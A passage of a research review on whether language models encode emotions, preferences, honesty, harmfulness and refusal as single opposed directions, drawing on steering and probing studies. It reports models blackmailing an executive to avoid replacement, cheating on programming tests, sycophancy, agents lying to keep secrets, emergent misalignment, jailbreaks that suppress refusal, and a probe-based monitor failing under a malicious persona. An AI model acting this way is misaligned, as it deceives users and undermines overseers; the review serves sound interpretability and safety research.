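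There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. Nearly all the words at the low end of the score are flat rather than negative, so the score mostly measures the presence or absence of congratulation. The choice of layer is a bigger concern. For each message, Venkatesh recorded the layer with the maximum effect, defined as the change in the score. Copying in bad news should lower the score, so the most important layer should have the most negative effect. The published definition doesn't mention absolute values. If the calculation used signed values, it would have picked layers where copying in bad news raised the score, or lowered it least.

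Venkatesh also mentions a simpler explanation, that words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognize without much context. The result would then reflect vocabulary more than valence.

Hollowell's study of six Gemma models used a different method and found a different order. It projected each emotion's vector at each layer onto the model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and checked how highly the emotion's name ranked. In the four smaller models, positive words had a median rank of about 1,000 to 1,900 at the first layer, while negative words had a median rank of about 6,700 to 11,300. In the two largest models, positive words entered the top 10,000 one or two layers before negative words did. By the final layer, negative words ranked slightly higher than positive words in all six models. Differences in word frequency didn't explain the early lead of positive words in the smaller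 models.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Patching measures which activations change the output, whereas Hollowell's projection, which Hollowell describes as exploratory, measures when a vector lines up with the word for an emotion. But the evidence that negative valence appears in earlier layers than positive valence now comes from only three small models and a questionable choice of layer. Even if the difference in depth were well established, it wouldn't show whether the two share one axis, because a model could detect bad news in early layers and good news in late ones and still represent them as opposite ends of one direction.

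### Emotions that change behavior

Steering experiments can test whether emotion vectors influence what a model does, and whether good and bad emotions push in opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs from a list of 64 activities, asked which it would prefer, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector's activation without steering had predicted the model's preferences. Claude's choices between activities therefore seem to depend on something like a general good–bad axis.

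The pattern is less clear for misconduct. In one test, an earlier version of the same model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects on these rates, and on how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Moving from strong subtraction to strong addition raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70% for "desperate" and lowered it from about 65% to 10% for "calm". But a single rate can't show that two vectors lie on one axis, because separate mechanisms can have opposite effects on the same behavior, as an accelerator and a brake do on a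 car's speed.

The transcripts suggest that the desperation and calm vectors are not opposite ends of one axis. When Sofroniew and colleagues added desperation, the model cheated with no visible sign of emotion. When they subtracted calm, it wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. In the blackmail test, subtracting more calm often led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. If subtracting calm were the same as adding desperation, the two should have produced similar transcripts as well as similar rates of misbehavior.

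Valence doesn't explain the blackmail results either. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous", an unpleasant emotion, increased it, and the model then justified its actions confidently, with few moral reservations. Adding anger raised the rate at low strength, but at high strength the model again exposed the affair instead of using it as leverage. Moving a model toward pleasant emotions is therefore not a reliable way to make it safer.

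The most obvious harm from pleasant emotions was sycophancy. Users made implausible claims, and the researchers rated the replies separately for sycophancy and harshness. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, and subtracting them reduced it but increased harshness. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, but their effect on sycophancy varied with how strongly they were added.

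One user claimed to have painted events before they happened, including a flood. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. Adding "loving" made it call the ability a profound gift. Subtracting "loving" made it reject the claim more bluntly than it had without steering, and subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

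These results make it hard to put sycophancy and harshness at opposite ends of one axis. On such an axis, anything that raised harshness would lower sycophancy, but anger, fear and desperation didn't do so consistently. They also count against a simple scale from good to bad. The unsteered reply was both warm and accurate, a combination that Sofroniew and colleagues recommend aiming for and compare to a trusted advisor.

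They also compared Claude before and after its training as an assistant. Readings rose for "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and fell for both "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". If the readings followed a single scale from good to bad, "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" should have moved in opposite directions. They probably fell together because both are high in arousal.

### An axis that depends on who the model is playing

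An axis that predicts a model's preferences seems like the best candidate for a general axis from good to bad. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly offered each model two tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which it completed, and assigned the tasks scores that best explained its choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

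Without further training, the task-preference probe scored true statements higher than false ones in both models. Under Gemma's default persona, it also scored responses to benign requests well above responses to harmful ones. Truth, harmlessness and preference therefore overlap on this direction, which is roughly what one would expect if the models had a general good–bad axis.

The ordering reversed when the researchers instructed Gemma to play an evil character. They compared 500 harmful tasks with benign rewrites on the same topics. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the benign ones under the default persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil one. A similar probe on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a text is about but has no persona to adopt, showed no such reversal. The original probe also predicted the evil character's choices with a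 correlation of 0.24, although that character's preferences correlated at -0.15 with the default assistant's. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, it should have done no better than -0.15.

Steering supports the same interpretation. Adding the vector to one task's description and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on the sign. This worked for the other personas too. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. It also changed the default assistant's behavior, but did not measurably change how evil the assistant was.

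So the direction seems to represent what the active persona values rather than what is morally good. Pushing a model toward the "good" end can make it behave worse. Gilg and colleagues report that the direction can also override refusals of harmful requests, and they warn that a probe built under one persona may be misleading under another. A monitor that treats a high score as a sign of safety would fail when the model has taken on a malicious role.

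The experiment can't show whether liking and disliking are two ends of one feature, because a single score per task can't distinguish ambivalence from indifference. When Gilg and colleagues steered on only one of two benign tasks, subtracting the vector could make the model reject that task every time, while adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They attribute this asymmetry to the model already valuing most benign tasks highly, which left little room for an increase. Separate features for liking and disliking could also explain it.

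### Does bad behavior spread along a shared direction?

Behavioral traits sometimes change together, which suggests a common cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In unrelated conversations, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Sofroniew and colleagues cite a similar result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged research code.

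One explanation is that all these behaviors share a direction, so training a model on one moves it toward the rest. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found evidence for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They extracted a misalignment direction from one copy trained on harmful data, and ablating it greatly reduced misbehavior in copies trained on different harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after such training. They found several latents associated with misaligned characters, and the one they called the "toxic persona" latent controlled the behavior most strongly.

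Similarity between retrained models is weak evidence by itself, since training can add a common component even to copies that learn opposite traits. The ablation result is stronger evidence because ablating the shared direction changed behavior. To show that this direction is specific to misalignment, researchers would also want to confirm that ablating it leaves the effects of harmless training intact.

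Some effects of the bad training were specific to its subject. Soligo and colleagues trained one copy of the model by adding only nine small components, each of which could write along a single direction. Six contributed to misalignment in general, while two mainly affected behavior on the subject of the training data. This resembles the geometry in which traits share a common component but also have parts of their own.

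Bad traits can share a component without being the opposite of good traits. After the ablation, the models behaved roughly as they had before the bad training, as we would expect if misalignment were a feature that can be present or absent. To show that the opposite direction represents good traits, researchers would have to subtract the misalignment direction from an ordinary model and find that the model became more honest or considerate.

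The persona results suggest another way for traits to change together. If a model learns to play a malicious character, it can start to deceive, insult and sabotage all together, because such characters do so in text. Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment when users in the examples requested it for a security class. This fits the persona explanation, since code written for that purpose is little evidence of the writer's intentions. Deception and cruelty could have completely separate directions and still increase together when the model adopts a malicious character. Steering with the shared direction and rating each behavior separately would help distinguish the two explanations, because a single misalignment score can't show which behaviors changed.

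## Is deception the negation of honesty?

Researchers who look for a direction that separates honesty from deception have used at least three contrasts. Some compare true statements with false ones, some compare instructions to be honest with instructions to lie, and some compare revealing information with keeping it secret. These three differences usually occur together, but each can occur without the others.

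| Case | Is the statement true? | Is the speaker trying to mislead? | Is the speaker holding something back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief denies a theft | No | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor sincerely repeats an outdated fact | No | No | No |
| A salesman misleads a buyer with carefully chosen facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer openly declines to discuss a client | Yes | No | Yes |

A model could represent truth on a single axis and still have separate features for openness and concealment, so the evidence for each contrast has to be assessed separately.

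### True and false statements

The case for a single axis is strongest for truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found evidence that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so one direction separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia". Negated statements are a harder test. A direction that tracks truth should also rank "Paris is not in Australia" above "Paris is not in France", but early probes often failed to do this.

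Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in 2024 with two directions. In their account, a statement's activation is roughly

μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and -1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, ignores polarity (whether the statement contains "not"). The other direction, t_P, reverses with it.

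| Statement | True? | Component along t_G | Component along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | -1 | -1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | +1 | -1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | -1 | +1 |

The last column is positive whenever the city is in the named country, even if the statement contains a "not". So t_P may reflect an association between the two names more than a judgment of truth. Affirmative statements can't distinguish these two explanations, because they are true exactly when the city is in the named country.

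The formula also predicts when a probe will fail. The difference between true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G - t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, with lengths G and P, the cosine similarity between these two differences is (G² - P²)/(G² + P²). When t_P is longer, the similarity is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank false negated statements above true ones.

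*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. By the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements well.

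At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%, which implies a cosine of roughly -0.6 between the two differences. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, which implies a cosine of 0. In later layers, t_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of how models represent truth.

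More capable models pass the negation test more often. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. To succeed, a probe only had to do better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). The layer used for Llama-3.1-8B was also close to the one where t_G and t_P were equally strong, so probes on a later layer might have succeeded on more topics.

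Training on both polarities helps too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes each fact in all four forms, then adds the affirmative and negated differences, which cancels t_P and leaves the general direction. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for such a direction in Qwen3-32B, on both affirmative and negated statements.

Models seem to represent negation with its own direction. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a negation direction from English and tested it in four languages. Adding the direction flipped the polarity of 48% to 100% of examples, depending on the model and language, and removing it flipped 77% to 99%. Models can therefore represent whether a sentence contains a negation separately from whether the sentence is true.

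A truth direction that still separates true from false statements when they are negated could combine two features, one for "true" and one for "false". A simple factual statement can't be both true and false, so none can be an example of both features at once. The one-feature and two-feature accounts differ only on where a model represents statements it can't classify as true or false.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) used invented names to write statements that are neither true nor false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, and another to do the same for false statements. Across 16 models, the two probes' directions had an average effective rank of 1.93, close to the value of 2 for orthogonal directions. Depending on the formula for effective rank, 1.93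 corresponds to a cosine of about -0.3 to -0.5. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

The invented names could also explain this result. Suppose true statements are at (1,0), false ones at (-1,0) and invented ones at (0,2), where the second number records unfamiliar names. Truth and falsehood are exact opposites in this example. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each gives (1.5,-1) for "true" and (-1.5,-1) for "false", whose cosine is only -0.38. Both directions point away from unfamiliar names, which hides the opposition just as a shared neutral baseline does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation. Statements about real but obscure towns would be a fairer comparison.

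A single truth axis therefore best describes how the middle and later layers of capable models represent facts the models have learned. The finding that "true" and "false" have separate directions isn't strong enough to overturn this, but it does show that a probe with only two possible answers will mislabel statements about things the model hasn't learned.

### Truth and honest intent come apart

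A truth axis would be enough to detect dishonesty if models represented every lie as a false statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes each worked well on the other four kinds, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

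In one test, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement met the user's expectations and a true one counted as a lie. A probe that tracked only literal truth should have scored close to 0 on this test, and a probe that tracked whether the model met expectations should have scored close to 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the probes measured a mixture of the two, or neither.

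Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the data, and it did well everywhere. This is surprising, because the dishonest role reverses which statements count as honest. The model's activations must therefore contain linear information about both whether a statement is true and how it relates to its context.

They also found that ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. A version that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot explained 98%. Two probes can be at a wide angle and still give almost the same readings if they differ mainly along directions where activations barely vary. A cosine near zero between an honesty probe and a deception probe is therefore weak evidence that the traits are independent.

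### An axis trained to work both ways

Zou and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to capture honest intent with one direction. They prompted models to act honestly or dishonestly, found the main direction along which the activations differed, and used it to detect lies and make models more truthful. This method treats dishonesty as the negative of honesty from the start.

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, took the single-axis idea further by training a model so that one setting has opposite effects at +1 and -1. The method has four main steps:

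1. Insert "honest" or "dishonest" into 800 pairs of otherwise identical prompts, and record the activations at the last token, before the model answers. The difference between the two is the reference direction, d.
2. Add adjustable changes to some of the model's weight matrices, controlled by a setting α that can be +1, 0 or -1.
3. Measure how α = +1 and α = -1 each change the gap between the honest and dishonest activations. Call these changes δ₊ and δ₋.
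4. Train the adjustments to make cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d) as negative as possible, with penalties for incoherent text and for effects on the answers that don't follow the order of α.

The product in the last step is -1 when the two changes point in exactly opposite directions along d. Training doesn't determine which sign makes the model more honest, so Clark checked this afterward with a small set of examples.

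Clark tested the method on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. The main measure, Steering F1, rewards changes in the intended direction and penalizes changes in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-1B.

| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers changed | Changed in the wrong direction | Control answers changed |
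|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompts | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Adding a fixed vector | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Prompts written by a stronger language model scored 13.0. AntiPaSTO also worked in OLMo-3-7B-Think, where prompting didn't. Telling the model to be honest and telling it to be dishonest both lowered its average score on honesty questions from 0.3 to -0.4. With AntiPaSTO, the score rose from -0.2 at α = -1 to 0.0 at α = 0 and 0.6 at α = +1.

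These results show that researchers can build a two-way control for honesty, but it isn't specific to honesty. It also changed nearly half of the answers to comparison questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, such as a favorite color. In the OLMo model, moving the control from -1 to +1 raised the honesty score by 0.8, the arithmetic score by 1.0 and the preference score by 1.6.

Clark trained for opposite shifts, so finding them is weak evidence of how the model represented honesty beforehand. The training goal also doesn't require the negative setting to produce dishonesty. Suppose the honest and dishonest activations are normally 3 units apart, and α = +1 widens the gap to 5 while α = -1 narrows it to 1. The changes are +2 and -2, which satisfies the goal perfectly, but the negative setting has only made the two sets of activations more alike.

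Clark checked whether models were harder to steer in one direction than the other, as they might be if honesty and dishonesty were separate features. Across 500 runs, the harder direction usually depended on the random starting point, and only 8% of questions showed a consistent difference. This supports a symmetric axis only mildly, because the training rewards symmetry and Qwen3 models were consistently easier to steer toward dishonesty.

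### Ordinary answers are already near the honest end

Comparing honest, neutral and deceptive instructions is a better test of the original geometry. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements true or false under each type of instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled 97.3% of simple affirmative statements correctly with a neutral instruction, 97.1% when told to be honest, and 10.3% when told to be deceptive.

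The activations showed the same pattern when Long and colleagues used SAEs to break them into latents and averaged each latent's strength for each instruction. The honest and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer, but the similarity between the honest and deceptive averages fell sharply between layers 10 and 16.

The honest instruction barely moved the activations. If an ordinary answer were halfway between honesty and deception, that instruction should have moved them about as far as the deceptive one did. Deception may be a separate feature that is normally absent, or there may be a single axis on which the model's normal answers are already at the honest end. These explanations are hard to tell apart because an honest instruction would have little effect in either case.

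A few latents accounted for much of the difference. At layer 16, one of the two most affected latents was active almost only under honest instructions. At layer 32, the pattern reversed. Long and colleagues describe these latents as flipping sign, but the plots show them switching on and off. They also report that honest and deceptive examples lie along nearly orthogonal directions. But that angle comes from plots of latent strengths, which could look the same if the SAE had split a single axis in two.

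Long and colleagues didn't steer with these latents, so their role in producing wrong answers is unknown. The setup is also a poor example of dishonest intent, because the user asks for a wrong answer and gets one, so nobody is misled.

### Are deceptive answers less stable?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found that deceptive answers were easier to disturb than honest ones. This suggests that deception is not an exact mirror image of honesty. If it were, the two would occupy regions of the same size and shape in activation space, and a random disturbance would be equally likely to push the model out of either.

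Researchers gave models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models favored the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers, or added random noise to the activations. All three interventions changed deceptive answers to honest ones more often than the reverse.

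The flip rates are partly a result of how common honest answers were. If every new sample had an 80% chance of being honest regardless of the first answer, 80% of deceptive answers would flip and only 20% of honest ones would, even without any difference in geometry.

A second test avoids this problem by using equal numbers of each kind. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of activations that led to the same kind of recommendation and the same option letter, and moved gradually from one to the other. A path "survived" if the probability of that letter stayed above 0.5. Each percentage in the table comes from 192 paths.

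| Model | Noise level | Honest paths that survived | Deceptive paths that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 100% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8 | 93.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0 | 89.6% | 85.4% |

The gap in Gemma is large. The biggest gap in Qwen is only eight paths, which could easily be chance.

Pairs of deceptive activations in Gemma were also less similar than pairs of honest ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 versus 0.94. Yuan and colleagues take this as further evidence that deception occupies scattered islands. But deception could be an exact mirror image of honesty and still produce these numbers, if the midpoint between them isn't zero. Suppose honest activations average 6 on some axis and deceptive ones average 4, so that they mirror each other around 5, and each activation also has its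 own unrelated variation with squared length 2.25. The expected cosine similarity is then about 36/38.25, or 0.94, for honest pairs and 16/18.25, or 0.88, for deceptive pairs.

Unequal stability is evidence against an exact mirror image, but honesty and deception could still lie on a single axis. Suppose a model answers honestly whenever a score is above 0, and the score is usually 2 for honest answers and -1 for deceptive ones. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 would flip about 2% of the honest answers and 16% of the deceptive ones. A single axis on which honest answers usually score farther from the threshold would therefore explain most of these results.

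The failed paths in Gemma are harder to explain this way, because if both ends of a straight path are on the deceptive side of a threshold, every point between them is too. But Yuan and colleagues used slightly curved paths and tracked the probability of a letter, so a drop in that probability doesn't show that the model was honest at that point on the path. They also measured what the models recommended to a user, which may differ from how a model represents its own deception.

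The evidence on intent is against a balanced axis with ordinary answers in the middle, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a lopsided axis or a separate deception feature that is usually off. Nobody has run the most useful comparison, which would measure an honesty vector and a deception vector, each against a separate set of neutral text, in situations where the model has its own reason to mislead.

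### Openness and concealment

A model can keep a secret without lying, by openly declining to answer. *Trilemma* (2026) gave AI agents a task to complete for an employee while keeping some information confidential. The researchers also told 100 agents to be honest, leaving them free to decline to give a reason. Of these, 28 made false claims, 38 misdirected others and 26 didn't deceive. Without the honesty instruction, the numbers were 30, 34 and 23, so the instruction made no clear difference. One agent acknowledged that a statement was false, then reasoned that "it's not a lie". Pressure to conceal often led these agents to deceive, but not always.

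Some of the evidence for separate features comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the model and found different latents for secrecy, for internal conflict, and for openness and honesty.

In their case study, a user asked the model to forget a word, and the model falsely claimed to have done so. The researchers then clamped the internal-conflict latent, holding its strength at twice its normal maximum. The model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget information. Clamping the openness and honesty latent instead also produced a truthful answer.

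Researchers can therefore make a model more truthful by amplifying a latent, without suppressing secrecy or deception, and more than one latent has this effect. One of them, internal conflict, isn't the opposite of secrecy in any ordinary sense. This favors separate features, but one conversation is weak evidence, and the SAE could have split a single axis into several latents here too. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such latents.

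Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) steered in both directions in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, so researchers can trace how latents in different layers affect each other. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They called a response deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. An open refusal would therefore count, so the experiment is about concealment, despite the paper's title.

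They found 112 relevant latents and steered the ten that appeared most often, by adding or subtracting five times each latent's own strength.

| Change to the ten latents | Concealing responses that became open | Open responses that became concealing |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 100% | 0% |
| Add | 50% | 21% |

Subtraction worked perfectly, but it reversed the latents instead of only removing them, turning a strength of 2 into 2 - 10 = -8. Setting the latents to zero might have worked just as well, because a model with no tendency to conceal a word would probably give it when asked. Comparing the two methods would show whether openness requires the reverse of concealment or only its absence.

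Adding the latents made half of the concealing responses open, which is hard to fit on one axis because pushing a model further toward concealment should never make it reveal the secret. A likely explanation is that multiplying ten latents by six disrupted the model, and a disrupted model often reveals the word. The controls support this. Subtracting the two most connected latents, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", made all the concealing responses open, while subtracting other pairs of the ten latents did so 45.8% of the time on average. Adding the main pair made 17.3% of open responses concealing, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs.

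Lim and colleagues also chose their latents partly because steering them changed the response, which makes success more likely. Still, the difference between the main pair and the others suggests that these two latents help the model keep secrets.

For concealment, then, separate features look more likely than a single axis, and the model seems to be open by default unless something causes it to hide information. This is the least certain of the three answers because the evidence comes from one conversation with an older model and one artificial task with a small model.

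## Are harmfulness and refusal the reverse of harmlessness and compliance?

"Harmless" usually means that harm is absent, and the contrary of "harmful" would be something like "beneficial". Refusal and compliance look more like contradictories, because a model that doesn't refuse a request usually answers it. But a model can also ask what the user means, or help with only part of a task. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three annotators reviewed 450 responses and disagreed about whether some 11% of them were refusals. One of the disputed responses asked for more details before recommending a restaurant.

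### A direction that switches refusal on and off

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in many open chat models. As Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *HARC*, Arditi's team computed this direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, at a token between the instruction and the model's reply. Models answered harmful requests when the team ablated the direction and refused harmless ones when the team added it.

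These results fit the view that refusal is a feature that is present or absent better than the view that refusal and compliance are opposite poles of an axis. If the model complies whenever refusal is absent, ablation should produce an ordinary answer, which is roughly what Arditi and colleagues found. With opposite poles, ablation should instead leave the model favoring neither refusal nor compliance.

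The argument assumes that zero is a neutral point, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* challenges that assumption. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its zero point can be anywhere. The paper proposes measuring refusal from the average activation on requests that the model answers, and replaces each activation x with

x - proj(x) + proj(c) + αr

where c is the answered average, r is the refused average minus c, and proj gives the component along r. Setting α to 0 gives every request the refusal component of a typical answered request, and setting it to 1 gives every request that of a typical refused one.

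Suppose the component averages 8 for refused requests and 2 for answered ones. The table compares three interventions.

| Intervention | Refused request (8) | Answered request (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Adding r once | 14 | 8 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 8 | 8 |

Here, ablation pushes both requests past the answered average. If the refused average were 3 and the answered average were -5, ablation would leave both requests closer to the refused average. So ablation can overshoot compliance in one model and fall short of it in another. The affine edit also produced coherent text in the model that had produced nonsense after ablation.

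Using compliance as the reference point doesn't show that compliance is the absence of refusal, since, as the paper notes, the same analysis would work with the roles reversed. The edit was also imperfect at 0 and 1, the averages for the two sides. In Llama 3 8B, values of about -0.5 and 1.5 gave the most consistent control. The paper suggests that the direction may be flawed or that ablation may not erase everything, and neither explanation requires a compliance pole.

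### Judging a request harmful without refusing it

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the refusal direction found with the original contrast could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using requests that the model wrongly refused or wrongly answered.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that a chat system places between the instruction and the reply. At each token, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, both the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

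| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, and those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. A model can therefore refuse a request it represents as harmless. It can also comply with a request it represents as harmful, as happens with some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that these prompts suppressed the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal strong.

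The harmfulness direction came from the first position and the refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone wasn't enough to show that the two represent different things.

The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion" task. They followed each request with the question of whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now called for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that often begins a refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

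| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Making a weapon | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's stated judgment in both rows. The refusal direction favored "No" whether or not the request was harmful.

Readers objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that "refusal" describes the direction's function, which is to make a model produce words that mean refusal. The context determines which words those are.

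This reply explains the last column, but it also makes the test less decisive. If the refusal direction contained some information about harm, that information would push the answer toward "Certainly", but the effect would show only if it outweighed the push toward "No". Answers unrelated to refusing, such as "A" and "B", would make the test fairer. The harmfulness results don't have this weakness, because the harmfulness direction moved the answer both ways.

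Subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model call a dangerous request safe, but this doesn't establish a "harmless" pole, because the request started out harmful. One could test for an opposite pole by subtracting the direction from an ordinary request and checking whether the model then called it beneficial.

Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness signal into a safeguard called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster the model's activation at the end of the instruction falls into. On requests that had jailbroken Qwen2 through persuasion, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal is useful as a detector because it doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. It changed little even when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions.

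### How separate are the two directions?

The cosine between harmfulness and refusal is low only in some layers. Chua and colleagues computed both directions in Llama 3.1 8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. The two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal in the late layers. Since the prompts were identical, any difference between the directions must come from the token position. Labeling one direction "harmfulness" and the other "refusal" depends on further evidence, like the model mistakes that Zhao and colleagues studied.

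Jailbreaks are another check, because they can change one signal without the other. Chua and colleagues measured both signals at layer 27 for three kinds of successful jailbreak.

| Request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmful, framed as a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Harmful, reworded | Suppressed | Active |
| Harmful, disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |
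| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |

All four combinations occur, which a single axis couldn't produce. The attacks in the third row succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so a high reading along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

For the first two kinds of attack, both signals became strong only once the model was writing its reply, too late to change what it did. To measure this, Chua and colleagues made new directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. The harmfulness direction was the average for harmful replies minus the average for benign ones, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. Because the harmful average enters the two directions with opposite signs, their cosine would be -0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart. The near-zero cosines they found in late layers are therefore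 weaker evidence of independence than they appear.

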